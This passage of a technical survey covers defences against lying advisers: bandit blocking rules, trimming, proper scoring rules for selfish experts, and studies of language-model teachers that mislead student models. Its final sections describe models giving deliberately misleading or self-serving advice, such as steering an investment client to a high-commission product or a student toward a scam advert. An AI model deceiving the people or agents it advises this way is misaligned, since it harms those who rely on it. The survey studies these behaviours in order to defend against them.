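The repaired rule blocks a teacher only if the student has pulled the recommended arm very little and has kept the same favourite arm for some time. In the simulations, a student at the end of phase 100 blocks only if it has pulled the recommended arm at most 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds and has kept the same favourite for about the last five phases. The proof uses stricter settings, which Vial and colleagues found too conservative in practice. Agent 7 had only just changed its favourite, so it would not have blocked agent 6 under the repaired rule.

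The second condition works because the student also advises its neighbours. If the student has had the same favourite arm for a long time, its honest neighbours have probably asked it for advice and heard about that arm. They should then recommend something about as good, so a neighbour that recommends a much worse arm is probably lying. If the student changed its favourite recently, honest neighbours may not have heard about the new one yet, so a poor recommendation is only weak evidence of lying.

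With this rule, each student's multiplier is K/n plus the number of liars among its neighbours, again leaving out constants. In a network with 100 arms and 20 honest agents, a student with one malicious neighbour has a multiplier of 6, however many liars are elsewhere. Distant liars can delay when the best arm reaches a student, but they don't affect how fast regret grows in the long run. The honest agents must still form a connected network without relying on liars to pass messages.

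Vial and colleagues repeated their earlier simulations on random networks, varying the chance that any two agents were connected. When that chance was 25%, students using the original rule did worse against adaptive liars than students that ignored the network and learned alone. At every level of connection tested, students using the repaired rule did better than students that learned alone and students that never blocked. When all agents were connected to each other, the original rule still did slightly better than the repaired one, because it blocks liars more aggressively.

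### What evidence each defence needs

A blocking student tests advice against its own rewards, so liars can't outvote honest teachers. Trimming has no guarantee when liars are in the majority, but with 1,000 arms, 20 honest agents and 100 liars, the full blocking bound is still about a third of the bound for learning alone under the same rule. The student doesn't need to know how many liars there are, but it needs a rough idea of the number of honest agents to decide how many arms to keep.

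Trimming has the better bound when there are few liars. If a designer sets DeMABAR's α to exactly the true share of liars and all agents can communicate with each other, DeMABAR's multiplier is K/(n − m), ignoring constants and an extra logarithm. The table compares the two methods for 100 arms and 20 honest agents.

| Liars | Blocking, m + K/n | Trimming, K/(n − m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
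| 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 | 24 | 100 |
| 20 | 25 | No guarantee |
| 95 | 100 | No guarantee |

The trimming column may be too favourable for large groups. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem in which agents pool their results through a central server. Its bound is proportional to α + 1/√M, where α is the share of liars and M is the number of agents, and the paper proves that no method can do better. With 10% liars, this factor is 0.2 for 100 agents and 0.11 for 10,000, and it never falls below 0.1. DeMABAR's bound has no such floor. The settings differ, but lies that survive trimming can still shift an average slightly, so it would be surprising if adding agents removed their effect completely.

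When liars work together, a student's own rewards are also better evidence than a comparison between teachers. *COBRA* (2025) describes a method that eliminates agents for overstating the quality of what they offer, checking each agent against data from the others. If several agents collude, that data becomes biased and the test may miss them. Vial and colleagues' guarantee holds under any amount of collusion.

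But blocking fails if an attacker can alter the rewards the student receives, since the student would then blame honest teachers for bad results. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* reports simulations of such an attack in which Zhu and colleagues' method, which is also based on UCB1, had nearly linear regret. Students that block teachers would probably do no better.

Bandits also make it unusually easy to trace a failure to the advice that caused it, because the student can keep pulling the recommended arm and observe its rewards. In the grid world, the student learns much less about the advice from the reward for a single move. Vial and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

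### What a wrong accusation costs

A trimmed mean constantly discards honest reports, but the student considers every teacher again in the next round. The resulting loss is small but lasts as long as the student uses the method. The same is true of noise, which keeps sending some requests to worse teachers. With blocking, most of the loss comes early. A student may have to wait to hear about the best arm, and the wait can be very long in a sparse network, but after that its honest teachers stop making the mistakes that lead to bans.

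That last point depends on honest teachers improving until they are nearly always right. Suppose a teacher is right 90% of the time and never improves, as may be true of a language model that nobody is training further. If a student asks it in every phase, the first mistake comes after about ten phases on average and leads to a ban until about phase 100. The next mistake, around phase 110, leads to a ban until about phase 12,000. The student would therefore spend nearly all its time without a teacher that could have helped it, whereas a student using trust scores would keep asking.

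The original blocking rule can also leave a student worse off than if it had never asked for advice. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' trimming method, the rule does not fall back on the student's own average.

### Liars that usually give good advice

Under the trust scores described earlier, a teacher with 90 good outcomes could lie 30 times before the student dropped it. With blocking, a good record doesn't protect a teacher. If a teacher gives good advice until phase 100 and then one recommendation fails, the student blocks it until phase 10,000. However, because the student waits for advice to fail before blocking, a liar can choose when to lie. For this reason, Vial and colleagues suspect that regret must grow in proportion to the number of liars. A rule that blocked liars before they misbehaved would also block honest agents that had behaved in exactly the same way.

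In a bandit problem, the student can recover from one bad recommendation, because following it wastes only the pulls needed to rule out one arm. Blocking the teacher afterwards doesn't help a robot that has already followed a false recommendation off a cliff. Trimming protects the robot better, as long as honest teachers are in the majority and know the state, because it limits the effect of the first lie as much as that of any later one.

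Vial and colleagues also simulated liars that recommended the second-best arm to any student that didn't yet hold the best one, and bad arms to the rest. With half of all possible connections in place, students using the repaired rule had less than half the regret of those using the original. Students that trusted everyone did much better than they had against liars that gave only bad advice, but still worse than those using the repaired rule.

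No rule can identify a liar that never misbehaves while the student is watching, because the student has no evidence against it. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for teams in which some members secretly replace their assigned actions. These members interfere directly instead of giving advice, but as with a lying teacher, the learner has to judge the danger from results.

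Suppose a team can follow plan A or plan B, and each earns a reward of 1 per attempt as long as one compromised member cooperates. In one world that member could reduce plan A's reward to zero, and in another it could do the same to plan B. If it always cooperates, the two worlds look identical, so the learner can't find out which plan is safe. Sun and Wang prove that in at least one of two such worlds, the learner's choices over N attempts expose, on average, a total of at least N/2 in reward to an attack that a safer choice would have prevented. This holds even if the learner knows which member is compromised.

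Their own learning method does not involve identifying the attackers. It limits the reward the team actually loses, however the attackers behave, but it relies on a planning step for which they give no efficient procedure.

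## Rewarding teachers for telling the truth

Noise, trimming and blocking all take a teacher's motives as given, but a designer can also try to change what a self-interested teacher gains by lying. Most research on this idea concerns teachers that want influence, which means having the student follow them as often as possible. Such a teacher lies only if the student's way of judging teachers rewards lying.

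### Prediction with expert advice

Theorists study this situation as "prediction with expert advice", where the experts are the teachers. Each round poses a yes-or-no question, such as whether a corridor is clear. Every teacher reports a probability of "yes", the student combines the reports into its own prediction, and then the answer comes out. The student gives each teacher a loss between 0 and 1 for its report and multiplies that teacher's weight by

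1 − η · loss

where η is a learning rate. Teachers with small losses keep more weight, and the student relies on them more. Regret here is the student's total loss minus that of the best single teacher in hindsight. If the teachers are honest and the student follows them at random in proportion to their weights, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

But weight is also influence, so a teacher that wants influence will report whatever minimises its expected loss. Suppose it believes that the corridor is clear with a probability of 70%. Absolute loss is the distance between the report p and the answer, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The teacher then expects a loss of

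0.7 · (1 − p) + 0.3 · p = 0.7 − 0.4p

which keeps falling until p reaches 1. Under squared loss it expects

0.7 · (1 − p)² + 0.3 · p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

which is lowest at the truth.

| Report | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% (the truth) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Exaggeration destroys information the student needs. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives an example in which one teacher is sure of "yes" and another puts it at 49%. Their average belief is nearly 75%, but under absolute loss the second teacher reports 0%, so the student sees a tie. This matters in practice because the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight was then rating pollsters mainly by absolute loss.

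### The price of honesty

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each teacher wants the highest expected weight after the current round. They prove that a weight rule makes honesty a teacher's best strategy exactly when the rule is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule grades probabilities so that stating one's true belief gets the best expected grade. Squared loss is proper, unlike absolute loss, so a student that measures its success by squared loss can use the ordinary weight rule with selfish teachers.

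A student that must answer "yes" or "no", and loses 1 for each wrong answer, has a harder problem. Its own loss is absolute loss, but if it scores teachers that way, they exaggerate. A student that always picks the answer with more weight behind it loses at most about twice as much as the best teacher in the long run if the teachers are honest, but can lose four times as much if they are selfish.

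The proof of the factor of four uses two teachers, one always reporting 0% and the other always 100%. The student is wrong in all T rounds. One teacher is wrong in each round, so the better one is wrong at most T/2 times. Whenever a teacher is wrong, its real belief is close to 50%, so its loss from an honest report would have been only about a half. The better teacher's loss, measured by its beliefs, is therefore about T/4, while the student's is T.

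Switching to the spherical rule, which is proper, lowers the factor from 4 to at most 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If the student may choose at random, a version based on squared loss achieves 2.62. With honest teachers, such a student could bring the factor close to 1.

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the student has to score teachers by one measure while its own loss is calculated by another. A teacher that always says 50% and one that is always certain but right half the time both have an average absolute loss of 0.5 per round. Their average squared losses are 0.25 and 0.5, so the first teacher gets more weight. If it then becomes certain and wrong, the student will keep following it for some time. Roughgarden and Schrijvers use this kind of example to show that the spherical rule's factor can't be below 2.2. They also prove that, under mild technical conditions, no weight rule brings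 average regret under absolute loss to zero when teachers are selfish, whether or not the rule makes them honest.

These are worst cases. In a simulation with ten teachers that drifted between being well informed and badly informed, students using proper rules lost only about 2% more than the best teacher after 10,000 rounds, and 0.3% more after 200,000. Students using the ordinary rule, with teachers that exaggerated, still lost 14% more after 200,000 rounds. The choice among proper rules made little difference.

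### Honesty and vanishing regret together

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that weight is the wrong measure of influence, because doubling every teacher's weight doesn't affect whom the student follows. They assume instead that a teacher wants to maximize the chance that the student chooses it next, which is its share of the total weight.

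Under this assumption, squared loss no longer guarantees honesty. Suppose a teacher believes "yes" has a probability of 50% and its two rivals both report 0%. If the answer is "yes", the rivals lose weight, so each unit of the teacher's own weight becomes a larger share of the total. The teacher therefore benefits from reporting more than 50%, which reduces its loss if the answer is "yes" and increases it if the answer is "no". With equal starting weights and η at 0.3, its best report is about 52%, rising to about 59% with a hundred such rivals.

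Freeman and colleagues fix this with a rule borrowed from betting. Each teacher stakes a fraction η of its share against the others, and the new share is

share × [1 − η · (own loss − average loss)]

where the average counts each teacher in proportion to its share. Suppose three teachers with equal shares report 70%, 50% and 0%, and the answer is "yes". Their squared losses are 0.09, 0.25 and 1, with an average of about 0.45. With η at 0.3, their shares become 36.9%, 35.3% and 27.8%. The shares always add up to 1, so the student never has to rescale them, and rescaling was what caused the distortion. A teacher's new share now falls in a straight line as its own loss rises, so it does best by minimising its expected squared loss, which means telling the truth. Staking only a fraction also matters, because a teacher that bet everything could lose nearly all its influence in a bad spell and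 take a long time to recover.

They prove that with K teachers and T rounds, the student's regret is at most

2 · √(T · ln K)

For ten teachers and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 304, or 0.03 per round. It doesn't contradict Roughgarden and Schrijvers' impossibility proof, because that proof covers absolute loss and this bound covers proper losses such as squared loss. The earlier limit still applies to a student that is penalised for each wrong move.

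Often a student asks only one teacher at a time. It then sees only that teacher's report and has to estimate the others' losses. Freeman and colleagues' version for this case occasionally picks a teacher uniformly at random, and its regret is at most

2 · (4T)^(2/3) · (K · ln K)^(1/3)

For ten teachers, this comes to 0.67 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.14 after a million. Since no loss exceeds 1, the guarantee is weak in short runs.

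The methods did better than that when Freeman and colleagues tried them on forecasts of 267 American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. The rule for students that see every report did almost exactly as well as a standard rule with no honesty guarantee, and the one-teacher version did only slightly worse than its standard counterpart. Another standard method, Hedge, did better than both rules that see every report. However, every method received the same recorded forecasts, so the test measured how much performance is lost by using the honest rules, not how much is gained by discouraging lies.

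### Choosing several teachers

A student may want a panel of m teachers rather than one. It could treat every possible panel as a single expert, but 100 teachers can form about 75 million panels of five. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, offer two quicker methods. They score teachers by squared loss and assume that each teacher wants to be on the next panel.

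In one method, the student adds random noise to each teacher's total loss and picks the m lowest. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution with an average size of s, a teacher's best report lies within

2 / (s − 2)

of its true belief. The noise grows with the planned number of rounds. With 20 teachers, a panel of five and 284 rounds, s is about 14, so a teacher that believes 70% might report anything from 54% to 86%. Over 10,000 rounds the margin shrinks to 2.4 percentage points. Regret is of the order of √(T · ln(K/m)), and the near-honesty also holds for teachers that care about later panels.

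Gaussian noise doesn't work because its extreme values are too rare. A teacher far behind the leaders has only a small chance of being selected, and one lucky extreme report multiplies that chance many times over, so the teacher has reason to gamble on one. Under Laplace noise, the same lucky report multiplies the chance by at most a fixed factor, however far behind the teacher is.

The other method fills each place on the panel with a separate copy of Freeman and colleagues' rule. It makes exact honesty optimal for teachers, but regret grows by a factor of about √m for a panel of m teachers, or 2.2 for a panel of five. The method also works when the student needs only one panel member to be right, so that a second teacher with the same strengths adds little. In that case, the bound compares the student with only a fraction of the best panel's value, though never less than 63%, because finding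 the best panel can take too long even in hindsight.

Sadeghi and Fazel found that the two methods performed similarly on another season of football forecasts. For the noisy method, they simulated dishonesty by adding random errors within the allowed margin. A teacher that chose its errors to gain influence could do more harm than these random errors did.

### Teachers who plan ahead

Freeman and colleagues' rule makes honesty optimal for a teacher that considers only the next round. A teacher that cares about later rounds can sometimes gain by misreporting, although in their examples it gains very little. They proposed a lottery that removes this incentive but couldn't prove that its regret vanishes. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi proved vanishing regret for a modified lottery in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (2025).

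Their lottery hands out penalty points. Before each choice, the student goes back over all the past rounds. For each one it draws one teacher at random, and that teacher receives a point with probability

½ + ¼ · loss

where the loss is the teacher's squared loss in that round. The student then follows the teacher with the fewest points, and draws everything afresh before its next choice.

A teacher's report affects only its own chance of a point for that round, and an extra point never helps it, so it wants the lowest possible expected loss whichever future round it cares about. If the student draws the teacher that believes 70%, that teacher has a 55.25% chance of a point after an honest report and a 57.5% chance after reporting 100%. Only one teacher per round can receive a point. If several could, a teacher would again care whether it did well in the same cases as its rivals, and Komiyama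 and colleagues prove that honesty would no longer always be optimal.

With N teachers, regret is at most of the order of √(TN) · log T. If the student sees only the report of the teacher it follows, it sets aside a share (N/T)^(1/3) of rounds in which it picks a teacher at random, and runs the lottery on those rounds alone. With ten teachers and 10,000 rounds, that is one round in ten. Regret is then at most of the order of

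T^(2/3) · N^(1/3) · log T

Without constants and the logarithm, the two bounds are 316 and 1,000 in this example, while the best possible for honest teachers and a student that sees every report is about 152. The logarithm would multiply both bounds by about nine, bringing the larger one to about 9,000, which is close to the most a student could lose in 10,000 rounds. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that √(TN) is the lowest regret any exactly honest method can achieve, but haven't proved it. They also point out that the student can get back to the lower bound by hearing from just one extra teacher, chosen at random, in each round.

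The proof requires each teacher to believe that the rounds, including its rivals' results in them, are independent. Suppose a teacher has one rival, which is either good in every round or bad in every round, and the teacher can win only if the rival is bad. The teacher should then tailor its first report to the case where the rival does badly, because its report makes no difference if the rival does well. Learning agents may well violate the independence assumption, since a rival that misjudges one state has probably misjudged similar ones.

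### Agents that let others explore

Some self-interested agents harm a group by staying silent. When agents share results from the same bandit problem, each prefers that the others explore, because it can learn from their results without exploring itself. If every agent waits for the others, the group loses the benefit of working together.

Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, propose a scheme called CAOS, in which the only reward for cooperating is information. Each agent wants as much reward for itself as possible over the whole run. A round goes as follows:

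1. Each agent compares its expected future reward inside the group with what it could earn alone. If staying isn't better, it leaves for good.
2. The remaining agents pull the arms that a shared algorithm assigns them.
3. They show one another which arms they pulled.
4. Those that pulled the assigned arm exchange their rewards, and then forward everything they received.

Agents show their arms before exchanging rewards because otherwise one of them could pull the arm that currently looks best, collect the others' findings and then leave. Forwarding keeps everyone's information identical, so all the agents agree on who is still in the group and whether it is worth continuing.

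Barnea and colleagues prove that following CAOS is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent gains by deviating alone. If the shared algorithm gives every agent the same arm in each round, no agent has higher regret than it would under unconditional cooperation. When m agents use a version of UCB1 on K arms, each agent's regret is of the order of K · log T / (mΔ), so each of 20 agents incurs about a twentieth of the regret from exploring.

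The guarantee is weaker when the algorithm divides the work unevenly. Suppose an agent working alone would have a regret of 100. In a group of ten, the algorithm picks one agent at random to have a regret of 200 so that the others have only 22 each. The average is about 40, but the chosen agent would do better alone, so it leaves. The algorithm then picks another, which also leaves, and this continues until all ten work alone.

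CAOS addresses agents that withhold results but not agents that invent them. Barnea and colleagues assume that others can verify every pull and reward, for instance because the environment signs them digitally, and leave forged reports to future work. The scheme also does not guarantee that cooperation will start, because working alone is also an equilibrium if everyone else works alone.

### When honesty stops paying

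The forecasting results assume that the student learns the answer to every question, whatever the student predicts. In the grid world, the student learns only what follows from the move it makes. A teacher that thinks a corridor is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and says so, expects a squared loss of 0.25 if the student goes in. If the teacher instead reports that the corridor is certainly dangerous, the student may stay out and never score the report. The teacher then avoids the loss, but the student may miss a good route.

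When the correct answer never becomes known, a designer can use peer prediction, which rewards a teacher according to how well its report helps predict another teacher's. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that peer prediction elicits what is common knowledge among the participants rather than the truth. It also cites a study in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though honesty was also an equilibrium.

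Teachers may also collude. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that proper scoring rules keep groups honest too, but their proof adds up the weight each member expects for itself, given its own belief. Teachers that can compensate one another afterwards can do better by misreporting. Suppose two teachers with equal weights believe 50% and 90%. If both report 70%, their combined squared loss is 0.18 instead of 0.26 when the answer is "yes", and 0.98 instead of 1.06 when it is "no". Their loss falls by 0.08 either way, and they can split the gain. The student's average forecast is the same at first, but the student can no longer find out which teacher knows more.

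A teacher who registers under several names does less damage here than under voting or trimming, because the student judges every name by real outcomes. Going from 10 names to 1,000 raises Freeman and colleagues' bound for 10,000 rounds from 304 to 526. The bound for the penalty lottery rises tenfold, because it grows with the square root of the number of names.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the teacher wants only influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because audiences dislike surprise showers. Similarly, suppose the teacher sells electricity, like the one in the cheap-talk example, and the student asks whether a free charger nearby is working. The teacher believes there is a 70% chance that it is, but reports 0%, which adds 0.49 to its expected loss. Under Freeman and colleagues' rule, with three equally trusted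 teachers and the learning rate η set for 10,000 rounds, the lie lowers its share by about a tenth of a percentage point. The drop is this small because the low learning rate that makes regret vanish also reduces the penalty for each lie. If the drop lasts, the teacher loses about 11 later choices by lying at the start, about 6 by lying halfway through, and none by lying in the last round. It will lie if one sale is worth more to it than the choices it would lose.

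### Teachers that profit from the student's mistakes

A malicious teacher values influence only as a means of doing harm, so it will give up some influence whenever a lie does enough damage. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a student with one honest teacher, which is right with probability μ, and one malicious teacher, which knows every answer in advance. Under the classical weight rule, the malicious teacher can push the student's average loss above the honest teacher's error rate of 1 − μ, but not above 1 − μ². If μ is 0.7, the student's loss is more than 0.30 and at most 0.51. An adaptive version of the rule is asymptotically optimal for the student.

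Freeman and colleagues' regret bound still holds when teachers are malicious, although their honesty guarantee doesn't. The bound compares the student's loss with that of the best teacher's reports, and its proof doesn't depend on the teachers' motives. Suppose one of ten teachers is honest and has an average squared loss of 0.21. Over 10,000 rounds, the student's average loss is then at most 0.24, even if the other nine are malicious and work together. The student doesn't need an honest majority or to know who is lying, but it does need to see every report and every answer. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.25, so the benefit is small until the run is much longer. After a million rounds, the bound is 0.213. The bound also assumes that no single mistake adds more than 1 to the loss, so it doesn't cover irreversible damage.

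Competitors are a milder case than malicious agents, because they want to learn well themselves and also want others to learn badly. Dorner and colleagues model firms that pool their estimates of some quantity. Each firm's reward is

average squared error of the others − λ · its own squared error

where λ says how much it cares about its own accuracy. Suppose five firms send estimates to a server, which returns the average. If one adds 10 to its report, the average is off by 2. The liar knows this and subtracts 2, so the lie costs it nothing and harms everyone else. Dorner and colleagues prove that rational competitors will often distort their reports so strongly that pooling becomes useless.

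Their main remedy is a set of payments that penalise firms whose observable behaviour suggests cheating. The payments cancel out on average when everyone is honest, so firms still have reason to join. For simple averages, the server can instead return noisier estimates to suspected cheats, without using money. Both methods work only if the liar cares about money or its own accuracy, and an agent that cares about neither would still lie.

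Payments can also be attacked. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) studied simulated robots that learn to reward one another for cooperating. A single hostile robot sharply reduced how often the team completed its task by manipulating those rewards. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that robots should keep some exploration that doesn't depend on the reward exchange, or that a central unit should manage the payments, but they haven't tested either safeguard. The second would also require every robot to trust the central unit.

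## Advice between language models

A teacher in the grid world sends a move or a row of numbers, whereas a language model sends a written recommendation with reasons, which the student reads along with the rest of its prompt. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the student has to pick the best of four adverts for a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro. One is for a convertible at about half the price of the most expensive cars. A helpful teacher warned that this was suspiciously cheap, while a malicious one presented it as a saving of more than $40,000. Both messages rely on the same fact, so checking the facts in a message may not show whether it is honest.

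A student that is a language model can judge a teacher's reasons before it acts because, unlike a learner that starts with a table of zeros, it already has some relevant knowledge, such as roughly what used cars cost. But Saha, Hase and Bansal found in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023) that a teacher model could reduce a student model's accuracy to the level of random guessing by giving it deliberately misleading explanations.

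The student also learns differently. Most language models in use have fixed weights (the numbers set during training), so advice changes only the text of the current conversation, which can influence every later answer. Rewards gradually correct a false Q-value, but no similar process guarantees that a language model will recover within a conversation. A new conversation starts without the lie, unless somebody has saved it in notes, a shared memory or training data.

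### Which defences carry over

Defences that choose among teachers or count their answers don't depend on how the student learns, so they carry over best.

| Defence | Between language models |
|---|---|
| Noise in the choice of teacher | Carries over, but the chosen teacher's message still has its full effect |
| Majority vote | Carries over when the answers are options that a program can count |
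| Trimmed mean | Carries over only to numbers, such as price estimates |
| Track records and blocking | Carry over if the student has a memory and can tell how past advice turned out |
| Rewards for honesty | Carry over only if the reward affects what the teacher writes |
| A small weight on advice | No direct counterpart |
| Recovery through further learning | No counterpart within a conversation |

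BRNES can give advice a weight of exactly 15%, but a designer who tells a language model to give advice little weight can't set how much that advice will influence it.

Teachers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes, which weakens a vote among them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time chose the same name for their code branch. Track records also have a practical problem because many agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic notes that such agents have "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them.

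### Six students and a teacher with a hidden aim

Robinson and colleagues tested whether current models can resist a lying teacher. The teacher was GPT-5, which had access to the best choice at each step and had hidden instructions either to help the student or to mislead it. The student was told only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

The three kinds of task were all based on real material. In web navigation, the student followed links to find a safe game download and had to avoid sites with viruses. In online shopping, it chose among four adverts, one of which was a scam. In code merging, it chose among four proposed changes to a program, only one of which safely fixed a security flaw. The table gives the share of tasks each student solved, averaged over the three kinds.

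| Student | No teacher | Malicious teacher | Helpful teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Success fell by 41 percentage points on average, so the malicious teacher must have changed the outcome in at least about four tasks in ten. The success rates don't show exactly how often a student followed bad advice. Being good at a task gave little protection. Claude Opus 4.8 solved three of the four web navigation tasks alone and none with the malicious teacher, although it lost only 10 points in code merging. With only 24 tasks in total, the differences between models are much less certain than the overall drop.

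The students could often recognise bad advice when asked. They rated recommended actions from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (best possible progress), averaging −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail because they trust the teacher without evaluating its advice.

### Two ways to make students more careful

A simpler remedy is to warn the student in its instructions that the advice may be manipulative, and to tell it to follow the advice only if it believes the advice is correct. This raised the student's success rate with a malicious teacher from 31% to 49%, but lowered it with a helpful one from 91% to 76%.

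The other remedy, a "vigilance harness", keeps the teacher's arguments away from the student's judgement. It puts three questions to the student model in separate conversations:

1. What action does the teacher's message recommend?
2. How good is that action, from −1 to 1? (This question leaves out the message itself.)
3. What would the student do without advice?

A short program then updates λ, its trust in the teacher, which starts at 0.5. If v is the answer to the second question, it calculates

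p = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

λ ← λ + 0.5 · |v| · (p − λ)

The student follows the teacher if its trust in the teacher, λ, is greater than τ, its estimated success rate when working alone. If τ is 0.7, a first recommendation with a value of −0.5 lowers trust to 0.44, and the student ignores it. The student also ignores a good first recommendation with a value of 0.8, because trust rises only to 0.66. On a first decision, it accepts only advice that it values at about 0.9 or more. If τ is 0.2, the student follows even a first recommendation with a value of −1, because trust falls only to 0.25. When Robinson and colleagues tried that setting, students with a malicious teacher solved about 1% of the tasks.

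With τ set to each model's own success rate, the harness removed most of the harm from a malicious teacher, raising success to 67%. It also removed most of the benefit of a helpful teacher, leaving success at 74%, only 3 points higher than with no teacher.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common malicious teachers are. On these averages, a student solves the most tasks without protection if fewer than about 32% of teachers are malicious, with the harness if the share is between about 32% and 39%, and by ignoring all advice if it is higher. These thresholds are rough and treat every failure as equally bad, but they show that a student needs to use good advice as well as resist bad advice.

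A model also has to tell good advice from bad. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measures this ability separately from a model's general willingness to change its answer, though in its test the pressure comes from users instead of other models. Requiring evidence before a model changed its answer mainly affected that willingness, and only one model got better at distinguishing correction from manipulation. Robinson and colleagues' warning seems to have worked similarly, since students lost almost as much good advice as they gained in protection against bad advice.

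### Trusting a teacher's record

A student that can't judge a message might still be able to judge the sender. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) give the student a record of five earlier questions with each teacher's answers, followed by a new question and the teachers' new answers. Unlike the trust scores described earlier, the record doesn't show which answers were right, so the student has to work that out itself.

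Small models given all this at once learned to ignore the teachers' past record. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with two teachers, one always right and the other always wrong, and it reached 86.5% accuracy. When they swapped the teachers' behaviour on the final question, accuracy fell only to 81.1%, so the model must have been judging mainly by the new answers. When both teachers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%.

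Their remedy has two steps. The model first sees only the record and summarises how reliable each teacher is. It then answers the new question using the summary and the new answers, without seeing the record. During training it earns one reward for naming the reliable teacher and another for answering correctly. The small model got every test question right with this method. The split was essential, because adding the reward for naming the reliable teacher to the original one-step method lowered accuracy. In that case, the model used clues in the new answers to name the reliable teacher and still didn't learn to use the record.

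A harder test had four teachers, three of which gave wrong answers with plausible justifications, a majority that would defeat a trimmed mean. The table shows students' accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, when they saw the teachers' answers without their reasoning. Only the Qwen model had extra training. The last column covers cases where the teacher with the good record gives a wrong answer and one with a bad record gives the right one.

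| Student | Alone | Teachers, no record | Teachers with record | Record misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

The students that gained most from an accurate record also lost most from a misleading one. Compared with working alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 11 points higher when the record was accurate and 39 points lower when it wasn't. It would therefore do better alone if its trusted teacher gave it false advice on more than about 22% of questions. GPT-5-mini gained less but could apparently overrule a trusted teacher whose answer looked wrong.

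Zhou and colleagues also tried showing the student its own independent answer before the teachers' answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% alone but 35% when all four teachers were wrong, including the one it trusted. Seeing its own answer first raised this to 55%, still far below its score without advice.

A record of a teacher's past answers is also less useful on hard questions, because the student has to judge those answers too. The trained Qwen model picked out the reliable teacher 97% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 53% on GPQA.

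### Teachers with something to gain

In these experiments, researchers told the lying teachers to mislead. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) instead gave models a motive to give self-serving advice, without telling them to do so. In one of their five situations, a guide who can see a whole maze directs an explorer who can't, and earns a fee for each instruction. In another, an investment adviser earns its highest commission on the product with the lowest expected return and the highest risk. All four models tested, which had between 7 and 20 billion parameters, sometimes gave the self-serving advice.

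Merrill and Srivastava deliberately kept equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs, so their data don't show how often deception occurs. They also count every move off the shortest path in the maze as deceptive, which makes lies hard to distinguish from mistakes. Deception is easier to identify in the investment case, where one product is worse for the client in every respect.

They then looked for the point at which a model settles on deceiving. They cut off its written reasoning after a given sentence, had the model continue 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings. In 16% to 58% of deceptive runs, depending on the model, a single sentence raised the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points, usually a little after the halfway point. They could suppress the shift towards deception by altering fewer than 10% of the model's attention heads, the components that control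 which earlier words it draws on. This worked even in situations they hadn't used to select those heads. Unlike the earlier defences, this one works inside the teacher, so a student can't use it against another company's agent, whose model it can't change.

Persistent teachers are harder to resist than one would expect from the effect of a single bad message. In *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), 150 "Blue" agents try to reach destinations in a simplified New York, while 100 "Red" agents try to talk them into passing advertising billboards. No agent can see which side another is on. All the agents started as copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and both sides were retrained ten times on the results, so in this study the weights did change.

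Blue agents reached their destinations 46.0% of the time before training and 57.3% in the last round. They refused more than 90% of the Red agents' suggestions to go straight to a billboard, but even in the best round, 70.7% of them ended up at one. Repetition may partly explain this. An agent with a 90% chance of refusing each suggestion, independently of the others, has a 72% chance of accepting at least one of twelve. Of the agents that refused the first bad suggestion, 85% eventually gave in.

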